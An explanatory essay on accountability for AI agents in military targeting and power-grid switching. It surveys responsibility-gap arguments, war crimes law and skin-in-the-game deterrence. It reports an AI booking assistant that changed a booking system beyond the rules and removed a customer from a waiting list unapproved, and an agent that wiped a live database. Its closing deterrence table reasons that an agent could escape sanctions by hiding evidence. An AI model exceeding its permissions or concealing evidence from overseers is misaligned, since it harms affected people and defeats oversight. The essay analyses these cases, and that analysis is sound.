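# Agentic AI, accountability and irreversible military and infrastructure decisions

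## What are the decisions, and what does accountability mean?

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over many steps, planning and using software tools without a person directing each step. Such a system is called an AI agent, and today it usually runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. The US military is preparing to use agents in planning operations and finding targets. CISA (2026), the US government's agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, notes that organisations increasingly build them into mission-critical environments. Some decisions in these settings are irreversible because nobody can undo the harm they cause, as when a strike kills people or a wrongly opened valve releases a toxic gas.

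Societies have mostly controlled such decisions by holding the people who make them accountable. An officer who orders a strike on the wrong building may face an inquiry, a court martial and lasting shame, and knows this before giving the order. An AI agent faces none of these in the ordinary sense. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much this difference matters, and about whether the people and companies behind the agent can be held accountable in its place.

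In one example, a military headquarters must decide whether to strike a building that looks like a weapons store, based on drone imagery. In another, the control room of an electricity network must decide whether to open a circuit breaker, which would cut power to one district of a city but stop an overloaded line from failing. An AI agent could play a small or large part in either decision.

### How an AI agent works

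*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats this loop. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and the results into input it can process. A further layer, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services or gives it a memory. The word "plan" here describes a pattern of output, and Reid and colleagues stress that it does not imply human-like understanding or intent.

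In the grid case, an engineer might give an agent the goal of keeping every line below its safe load limit. The model first requests the current loads. The harness sends this request to the monitoring system (a tool call) and returns the readings (an observation), which show that one line is over its limit. The model then calls a simulator to compare ways of shifting the load, and chooses to open a breaker. The harness passes that command to the network's operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, and the loop starts again with new readings. In the strike case, the tools would be searches of intelligence databases, image-recognition programs and a list of available aircraft. The last tool call might be a message to a commander or, if the designers have allowed it, an order to a weapon.

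Power networks already contain many devices that act without human approval. A protective relay, for example, opens a breaker whenever the current passes a value that an engineer has set. It repeatedly observes and acts, and Reid and colleagues accept that rule-based automation, chess engines and self-driving cars all have such loops. An LLM agent differs in being general-purpose. An engineer can state beforehand what the relay will do at any given current, but nobody can list beforehand the steps an agent will take towards a loosely worded goal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor example from August 2026. An AI assistant asked to reserve gym classes altered an Australian booking system so that it could book earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had approved neither step.

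An agent also differs from a tool that only advises, which leaves a person to carry out the act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies in four other countries, contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use or act on. A single system can both act and advise. For example, an agent that decides for itself which classified databases to search is acting when it searches them, even if it only advises on the strike.

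### Who can stop the action

A harness may include approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person. The designer decides how many to include. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, and argues that a developer can change the level while keeping the same model and tools. A very capable agent may therefore have much less freedom than a mediocre one. At the highest level the user only observes, but most current agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

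For irreversible decisions the usual vocabulary is coarser and turns on whether a person can prevent the final act.

| Arrangement | The strike | The switching action |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop: the system cannot act until a person approves | The agent proposes the building as a target and waits for an officer's approval | The agent recommends opening the breaker and waits for an engineer's approval |
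| Human on the loop: the system acts unless a supervisor stops it | The agent starts the attack unless an officer cancels it in time | The agent opens the breaker unless an engineer cancels the command in time |
| No human in or on the loop | The system selects and attacks the building by itself | The agent opens the breaker by itself, and engineers learn of it afterwards |

If the person does nothing, whether through distraction, overload or a broken radio link, a system with a human on the loop will still launch the missile or cut power to the district, whereas a system with a human in the loop will wait for approval. The same arrangement can suit one of these decisions and not the other, because waiting is not always safer. An overloaded line may fail within minutes and take others with it, so a control room that waits for approval could end up with a larger blackout, while a headquarters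 that waits can often strike the next day instead.

These labels describe where a person stands in the process, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). "Meaningful human control" is a more demanding idea, requiring enough control that the outcome reflects human reasons and a person remains responsible for it. Its exact standard is disputed, and military rules set their own tests.

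### Accountability and its neighbours

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a narrow definition that makes the idea easier to test. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor the task. An officer might have to answer to a military court for a strike, and a control-room engineer to an energy regulator for an outage.

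For Bovens, publishing information is not the same as accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular body will examine the information. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from providing information without risk. Bovens includes both formal sanctions, such as fines, disciplinary measures and criminal penalties, and informal ones, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras or having one's reputation ruined. The latter happened to Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism.

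Moral responsibility differs from accountability. It means being a fitting target of praise or blame, which most philosophers take to require knowledge of what one is doing and control over it. An officer who knowingly orders an unlawful strike and then destroys the files is morally responsible but may never be accountable to anyone. A minister may have to explain a blackout to parliament, and resign over it, even if they could not have foreseen or prevented it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems appropriate for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it.

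Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and it can arise without fault. Depending on the law, an electricity company might owe its customers compensation for an outage even if every engineer acted with care.

Trust here means willingness to delegate a decision when some risk remains and someone has assessed and limited it. It concerns what will happen, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what has already happened. The prospect of recourse can support trust. Cranefield and Oren cite the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, who lists it among the preconditions for trusting autonomous systems, along with explanations of harmful decisions and checks that the system behaves as it should. But trust does not always require recourse against the device itself. Engineers trust a protective relay that no court could punish, because they have tested it and know what it will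 do. It is much less clear how far this reasoning applies to an agent whose steps nobody can list in advance.

### Which parts a machine could meet

Keeping records is the easiest part. Cranefield and Oren propose that an accountable agent should store a trace of each task: the state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered and chose, its justifications, and the results it observed. Software could keep a fuller record than an officer writing a log after a night shift. Cranefield and Oren leave open how much detail would be enough, and they doubt that a human reader could digest a complete trace, so the agent would have to supply a shorter account.

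That shorter account is harder to rely on. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the known faults of language models, so an agent's explanation of why it proposed the building may be fluent and wrong. The log of its tool calls is better evidence. Even an accurate account may omit what a court most wants to know. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that tracing an output back to its source data is necessary but not sufficient for military accountability, because knowing which data most influenced the output does not explain whether the action should have happened. A log might show that the imagery matched that of known weapons stores, but not why the danger to the family next door was acceptable.

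A forum can also question an agent and judge its conduct, to some extent. In Cranefield and Oren's example of an imagined earthquake-relief operation, an operator asks a delivery robot why urgent supplies arrived late. The robot had run into an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new aerial survey because a rule allowed one only when the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour. The exchange produces an explanation, a judgement and an improvement, but no penalty for the robot. This meets the standard for what the political scientist Jonathan Fox, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, calls soft accountability, the power to demand answers. Fox reserves hard accountability for cases where someone can also impose sanctions and compensation.

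Bearing consequences is the part of accountability that an AI agent may be unable to meet. An organisation can switch an agent off, retrain it or withdraw its permissions, and some theorists count the withdrawal of delegated power as a sanction. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to devote more resources to the goals for which it is accountable, to avoid being sanctioned. This works only if the designers gave the agent an objective that the sanction would set back. Even then, the setback may not resemble what an officer suffers on losing liberty or reputation. A well-built agent could already be called accountable under a definition that leaves out sanctions, but it would not qualify under Bovens's unless the setback does resemble the officer's loss.

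### Degrees of irreversibility

A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo or repair its main harm at an acceptable cost. Some harms, such as death, cannot be repaired at any cost. Others can be repaired with enough money. For example, a utility can replace a transformer burnt out by a switching error, though the new one may be expensive and slow to arrive. If repair would cost more than anyone would pay, as with some contaminated land, the harm is irreversible for practical purposes, though people may reasonably disagree about how high the cost must be.

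An act can also be reversible when some of its effects are not. An engineer can close the breaker again within minutes, and most of the district will have lost little, but this won't help a patient at home who died when a ventilator lost power. A commander can withdraw the strike order until launch, or with some weapons until shortly before impact. After that, the building can be replaced, but any deaths are permanent.

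Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it and what they prepared beforehand. The gym-booking agent could not restore the customer to the waiting list, but a staff member with the right access presumably could. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, on a business whose agent wiped a live database. Whether such a loss is permanent depends on whether anyone kept a backup.

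Cranefield and Oren list the remedies that may follow a failure: putting the original wrong right, punishing those responsible, compensating the victims, and changing the system so that the failure does not recur. All of these may be possible after a mistaken switching action, but a mistaken killing cannot be put right, and only the survivors can be compensated. Because accountability comes after the event, it protects the people at risk only if the prospect of being held accountable changes the decision beforehand. The joint guidance from the cyber agencies concentrates on this earlier stage. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, organisations should keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

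### What is in use and what is planned

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set up seven projects in its strategy memorandum, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what its users intend. Each project was to have a single accountable leader, who would report progress monthly. The memorandum makes these leaders accountable for delivery, but not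 for harm that the finished systems might cause.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is already in wide use, is older than the strategy and closer to an advisory tool. It combines intelligence from many sources and marks possible targets on a screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) describes demonstrations in which an operator selects a target that the software has detected and then compares the weapons available to strike it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the campaign against Iran. That averages about 340 targets a day, but the figure doesn't show how closely anyone examined each target.

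The Department of War announced Agent Network in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department stated that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, which would put a human in the loop for the strike. Even so, an agent that reduces thousands of reports to a handful of options strongly influences what the commander can choose. The department promised testing throughout development and fielding, so the tool is due to enter service before testing ends. A defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

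Other schemes are still only plans. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole team of agents, including analysts, to defend networks. The largest plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command does not yet exist, despite the headline *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It needs authorisation from Congress, and the target date is 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials intend to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the secretary can delegate existing authorities as necessary if Congress does not pass the legislation.

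## Is anyone responsible when an AI agent causes wrongful harm?

Nobody can imprison or shame an AI agent, so after a wrongful strike the bereaved and the courts will look to the programmers who built the agent, the officer who approved its proposal, and the commander who brought it into the headquarters. Some philosophers argue that these people may not be responsible either. Andreas Matthias argued this in 2004 about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, and Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit him with the term "responsibility gap". Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets.

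### The argument for a gap

Put together, Matthias's and Sparrow's reasoning has six steps:

1. A machine that learns or acts autonomously will sometimes do things that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
2. People are not responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.
3. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. So when such an act causes wrongful harm, nobody is responsible for it.
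5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

The reasoning up to step 4 applies equally to power grids and battlefields. Steps 5 and 6 come from Sparrow, who holds that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone answers for the decision to kill them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that was and their reasons.

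Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft correctly identifies them as surrendering, but perhaps calculates that guarding prisoners would require too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who might be charged in the pilot's place.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer has taken on the risk. The weapon's conduct also reflects their work less as it learns after delivery, and Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home.

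Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the officer's orders influence what happens without determining it, so punishing the officer would be unjust.

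The remaining candidate is the machine itself. An army could restrain or destroy it, but for Sparrow neither would count as punishment unless the machine suffered and people took its suffering seriously enough to feel that they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would no longer spare an army the loss of its soldiers. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain for the foreseeable future in the position of child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

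Sparrow's argument concerns a weapon that acts on something like its own beliefs and values, which is more than anyone needs to assume about an LLM agent. Matthias's version requires only unpredictability, which fits LLM agents better because nobody can list in advance the steps one will take. Much then depends on how specific a prediction has to be. An officer may be unable to foresee that the agent will mistake a particular building for a weapons store, yet know that it will eventually mistake some building for one. Most replies to Sparrow rely on this difference.

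Putting a human in the loop does not settle who is responsible. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display labels each object as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the software mislabels one. Much the same question would arise for a commander who chooses among options that Agent Network has assembled from thousands of reports.

### Blame, answers and prevention

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes four senses in which nobody may be responsible. A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame. Two accountability gaps arise when the people involved cannot explain what happened, either to those affected or, if they hold public office, to a public forum such as a parliament. A gap in active responsibility arises when people do not recognise, or cannot carry out, their duty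 to prevent harm.

A headquarters could close some of these gaps and leave others open. It could assign one officer to explain every strike to an inquiry and give another the duty of testing the agent each week, but there might still be a disaster for which neither deserved blame. The duty to prevent harm matters most to the people living near the target, and it is also the one that institutions can do most about.

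John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when someone dies, people want to see a wrongdoer punished, and may still want this when no one deserves punishment. The danger is that they turn their anger on whoever is nearest. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that even a successful legal case might neither deter future harm nor give victims the retribution they seek.

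### Answering for the decision to deploy

The most common reply to Sparrow is that people are responsible for activating the machine. On this view, step 2 is wrong as stated because the officer controlled whether to risk the particular killing, even though they could not control the killing itself.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives the most detailed defence of this kind, and applies it to weapons with no human in or on the loop. Wood also rejects step 1, at least for present machines, arguing that they do not decide anything and only carry out processes within limits that people have set. One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when tanks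 may be moving but farmers are probably not working. The officer can also require all its sensors to agree before it fires. Wood holds that if the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, it was still under the officer's control, just as a grenade is under the control of a soldier who throws it into a building knowing that civilians might be inside.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has already decided. Wood acknowledges that the defence depends on armies acting in good faith and officers understanding their equipment, and that it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which are the machines Matthias had in mind. Wood is more critical of software that recommends targets, since people may defer to it and stop making choices themselves ("will-offloading"). On this view, an officer who approves whatever an agent proposes could be exercising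 less control than one who launches a carefully confined weapon and has no further contact with it.

The reply works well when the officer deployed the weapon carelessly. But if the officer studied the weapon's limits, chose a sensible place and time, and a bulldozer driver still died, the officer took a reasonable risk and seems to have done nothing blameworthy. Wood would say that the officer is still the author of the outcome, but someone can be the author of a death without being guilty of it. Sparrow concedes that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically have this effect. Wood and Sparrow are therefore closer than they look. They disagree about how often a well-confined weapon would kill wrongly without anybody having been careless, and neither offers figures.

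*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, part of a training tool for the UK Ministry of Defence, summarises Deane Baker's comparison between the user of an autonomous weapon and a dog handler. A combat dog acts on its own and sometimes goes rogue, but the handler is still responsible for the harm it does, and an inquiry may also question the trainer or even the breeder. If the army destroys the dog, it does so to protect the public, not to punish the dog. The tool extends the idea to a neighbour who asks you to look after a dog and forgets to mention that it hates postmen. If the dog bites one, you are responsible, but the neighbour shares the responsibility. A software company that did not tell an army about a known fault would likewise share responsibility for the harm.

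Baker's example shows that people already live with agents they can neither fully control nor punish, and have worked out who must answer for them. It is weaker support for the claim that the handler deserves blame. Dog owners often have to pay for a bite however careful they were, which closes the accountability gap but not the culpability gap. Handlers also know their dogs well and can guess the worst a dog might do, which is harder with an agent that has access to a dozen software tools. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers can support a similar reply. International criminal law punishes those who recruit young children to fight, so an adult commits a crime by putting a child on the battlefield, regardless of who answers for what the child does there.

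Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This consent removes some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow. But a general who volunteers to take the blame for an act does not become guilty of it, and a court could not convict on that basis. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead divides responsibility for how a weapon behaves among many people across the whole chain of command.

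*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, May 2026) goes furthest, arguing that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and never from the technology. Filler's model of responsibility is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she remains responsible for the steering she delegated. On this view, commanders must not use a system in a setting where it is too unpredictable for them to foresee its effects, and those who authorise it anyway are culpable. Filler fears that leaders will treat confidence scores and validation procedures as a "moral car wash", so that killing feels technically authorised and no longer their own act.

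Filler is right that an institution can always decide who must answer for a harm, and the captain's case shows that it can impose a serious penalty without proving that she meant any harm. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but losing a command is not a criminal conviction. An institution cannot make someone guilty of a war crime by appointing them to explain a strike and resign over it.

### What a war crimes court must prove

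A war crime has a physical element, such as killing civilians, and a mental one. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) explains how the mental element applies to people who build or use autonomous weapons. They are criminally responsible if they use one to commit the crime (intent), if they know that a crime is virtually certain to result (knowledge), or, under some rules, if they know that a crime could result and go ahead anyway (recklessness). The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness. Carelessness is not enough to make the person who carries out the attack criminally responsible. Many national systems do punish grossly negligent killing, so an engineer whose agent blacked out a hospital might face a charge under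 national law that a soldier would not face at the International Criminal Court.

Heller thinks campaigners overstate the problem when they argue, as they often do, that nobody will be able to tell who was at fault because so many people are involved. A person who programs a weapon to commit a crime will probably leave a trace in its records, and with more people involved, it is more likely that at least one of them knew of the danger.

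Commanders have a separate duty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces modern command responsibility to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) notes that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges commanders to make sure their subordinates know the law and to take the necessary steps to prevent violations. A military commander who fails in this duty can be guilty of the subordinates' crimes. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known what they were doing, and failed to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the law here is stricter with the commander than with the person who fires.

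Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and nearly all scholars agree that a machine is not a subordinate in this sense. Heller explains that when a weapon kills the wrong people, the commander cannot be held responsible this way unless one of the humans who programmed or operated it committed a crime. If someone did, the prosecution need not name them. In the case of Naser Orić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough for the perpetrators to belong to a unit under the accused's control. A similar rule covers civilian superiors, such as the managers of a company's programmers, though they must have consciously disregarded clear information.

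### A mistaken strike

Suppose the agent in the headquarters finds drone footage of men carrying long tubes into a building and suggests that the building is a weapons store. The software has passed its tests and has no record of this kind of error. Two analysts look at the footage and agree. The officer reasonably believes that a strike would be lawful and approves it. The strike kills nine farm workers, and the tubes turn out to be irrigation pipes.

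On these facts, a court could not convict anyone. The officer killed civilians, but did not intend to and was not aware of any real risk of doing so. An honest mistake about the target removes the mental element of the crime, and according to Heller this is true even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The programmers did not know of the fault. The commander cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime because no subordinate committed one. Most scholars hold that a machine, such as the agent, cannot form a guilty state of mind. Crootof's *War torts* considers larger disasters, such as an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or shooting down an airliner, but the law would treat them the same way if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly.

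Small changes to the facts would alter the result.

| What is different | Whom a court might convict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer knew that the software confuses pipes with rocket tubes, and told nobody | The programmer | Knowledge of the fault, on Heller's view enough for aiding and abetting |
| The officer knew that the agent had made the same error last week, and approved the strike without further checks | The officer, where recklessness is enough | Awareness that civilians might die |
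| In addition, the commander should have known that the officer was approving such strikes, and did nothing | The officer and the commander | A subordinate's crime, and a failure to prevent it |

The programmer's conviction is the least certain. Heller bases it on a similar case, in which a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and only the programmer knows that it can't tell them apart. But aiding a crime normally requires somebody else to commit it, and here the officer is innocent. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who kept quiet to protect a contract had no such purpose. A prosecutor might have a better chance under customary law, or in a national court.

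A state may be responsible for the harm even if no individual is. International law attributes the actions of armed forces to their state, even when those forces exceed their orders, and a state that breaks the law owes reparation. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that this responsibility survives the use of autonomous weapons because a commander always has to authorise them. The article proposes treating weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation much like organs of the state, if anyone ever fields them. Gerald Mako is more doubtful in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Mako thinks it is difficult to attribute a system's unpredictable acts to a state, and points out that victims who sue often face state immunity and classified evidence.

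Attribution seems the easiest of these problems to overcome. An army that launches a weapon has acted, whether or not it foresaw where the weapon would go. The farm workers' families would have much more difficulty finding a court that will hear them and obtaining the software's records. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state breaks the law at all when its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. The British government maintains that existing humanitarian law has no gap concerning autonomous weapons. That may well be correct about which rules bind states, but it would still be possible that nobody is guilty of the nine deaths.

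### Does human warfare already have the same gap?

Heller objects to step 5. He accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, but denies that this is a reason to ban them. A soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral after mistaking them for Taliban fighters. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the figure for Afghanistan at 50%. If human soldiers already cause so many deaths for which no one is criminally responsible, critics need to show that autonomous weapons would cause more. Heller expects that in many situations they will eventually cause fewer.

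In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) acknowledges that an accountability gap already exists but disputes that anyone should accept it. Bo argues that it persists because the law mainly criminalises intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and people assume that some mistakes are inevitable. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels innocent, because the analyst felt pressed to give a low casualty estimate and the commander relied on it. Software that proposes targets adds another step to this process and gives the people involved something else to blame.

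Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly. Reliable statistics on human errors are lacking, and most armies are combining people with software instead of replacing them, so a single mistake may come from both. When Bo wrote, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Bo expects future cases to depend less on direct intent and more on failures to supervise and on risks that a user could have foreseen. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because nobody may be able to establish why an opaque system picked the target.

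In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) defends comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He argues that an army should use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must show that it does. Heller agrees that studying how humans and machines work together is important, but does not take up Bo's case for changing the law on accountability.

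Under current law, Heller has the stronger argument about honest mistakes. The irrigation pipes case would have ended the same way if a tired analyst had misread the footage without any software. That is a reason not to ban these agents, but it doesn't justify the existing rules, which are what Bo is really criticizing. The comparison also has to include the number of strikes. If an agent errs half as often per strike as a human analyst but allows an army to carry out four times as many strikes, the number of deaths nobody answers for will double.

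Heller's parallel is weakest in the kind of case Sparrow began with. The ambulance and the funeral are both errors of fact, but Sparrow's aircraft made no such error, and a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers to save the cost of guarding them would go to prison. The booking assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did something similar on a trivial scale, since it had read the list correctly and removing the customer served its goal. If an agent with access to weapons harmed people in this way, and nobody had foreseen it, there would be a gap in responsibility that human warfare does not have, because a human who did the same thing would be guilty. Heller would probably answer that engineers can program a weapon never to attack anyone it has identified as a civilian, and that soldiers are less dependable on this point. The strength of that answer depends on whether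 such a prohibition would hold.

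## What does skin in the game do, and can a machine have it?

A soldier ordered not to attack civilians also knows that he could go to prison for doing so. An engineer can give an AI agent the same prohibition, but cannot back it with the fear of prison. Critics often say that the agent has no "skin in the game", meaning that it suffers no consequences from its own bad decisions. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues in his book *Skin in the Game* (2018) that people who make major decisions should share in the risks. In a talk about the book, Taleb (2019) used the law code of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon about 3,800 years ago, as a model. The code required a builder's death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb reads this as a rule about risk more than revenge: "you cannot walk away from risks you've created for others".

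Personal stakes do several jobs at once for a human decision-maker, and an AI agent may lack one of them without lacking the rest.

### What personal stakes do

Skin in the game is most familiar as a deterrent. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, explain why Hammurabi's builder needed one. A builder always knows more about a house than the client or the inspector, and can save money by cutting corners in the foundations, where nobody will look. The threat of punishment works even where inspection fails, because the builder knows what is there. The penalty need not match the harm, but it must hurt the wrongdoer enough to deter him. Taleb and Sandis cite a puzzle from the Talmud about "an eye for an eye" in which the person who blinded someone was already blind, so the literal penalty would take nothing from him. Switching off an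 AI agent may likewise take nothing from it.

Stakes also remove bad decision-makers, including those whom no threat would deter. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, and an incompetent forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt. Taleb and Sandis say economists have concentrated on deterrence and neglected this filter. The filter can be brutal, because bad pilots die, as Taleb told his audience, and their passengers die with them.

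Third, skin in the game reveals how confident someone is. Taleb and Sandis would judge a forecaster by his portfolio rather than his opinions, and would want helicopter mechanics to be ready to fly, at random, in the helicopters they repair. Likewise, a commander learns more from an analyst who stakes a career on identifying a weapons store than from one who risks nothing. An AI agent risks nothing by attaching a confidence score of 95% to a proposal, but engineers can instead check whether proposals with that score turn out to be right 95% of the time. This works well for forecasts of electricity demand, because actual demand is known within hours, but less well for air strikes, because an army may never learn who was in the building.

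Finally, a person who bears the burden of a decision may show respect to those it affects. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that someone facing life in prison, or the refusal of life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. A machine would fail to show this respect even if its verdict were correct. The argument concerns judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties of care to the people they decide about, and Susienka treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject. An officer has no such relationship with the people in a suspected weapons store, although Sparrow similarly holds that an army owes its enemies someone who answers for their deaths. If a human would decide worse than a machine, many patients would presumably accept a little less of this respect for a better chance of survival.

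Stakes do not always improve decisions. A soldier who fears for his life may fire on a family car that approaches a checkpoint too fast, while a remotely operated machine could wait. A control-room engineer who expects blame for any blackout may hesitate to cut off one district until the whole network fails. Taleb and Sandis mention overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. They hold that exposure to harm is necessary for good risk-taking but may not be sufficient. The stakes that matter to the people at risk are those that make the decision-maker lose when they do.

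### The deterrence sum

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime and punishment treats deterrence as a comparison of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person refrains from a forbidden act when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *C* is what the sanction would cost that person, and *G* is the gain from the act. Suppose an officer could save time worth 10 units by skipping the final check on a target. The chance that an inquiry will find out is 0.3, and a ruined career would cost the officer 50. The expected cost is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so the officer does the check. If the chance of discovery fell below 0.2, skipping it would pay.

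An AI agent's gain of 10 might be faster progress on its assigned task, but *C* has to be a cost by the decision-maker's own standard. If the agent's objective rewards only completed targets, a sanction adds nothing to the sum, however severe it is. A designer could write a cost for sanctions into the objective, but the agent could then reduce its expected cost either by behaving well or by making discovery less likely.

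| Decision-maker (gain from the act: 10) | Chance of sanction | Cost to the decision-maker | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who expects an inquiry | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Refrains |
| Officer who expects to escape notice | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Acts |
| Agent with no cost for sanctions in its objective | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Acts |
| Agent with a cost for sanctions in its objective | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Refrains |
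| The same agent, if it can hide the evidence | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Acts |

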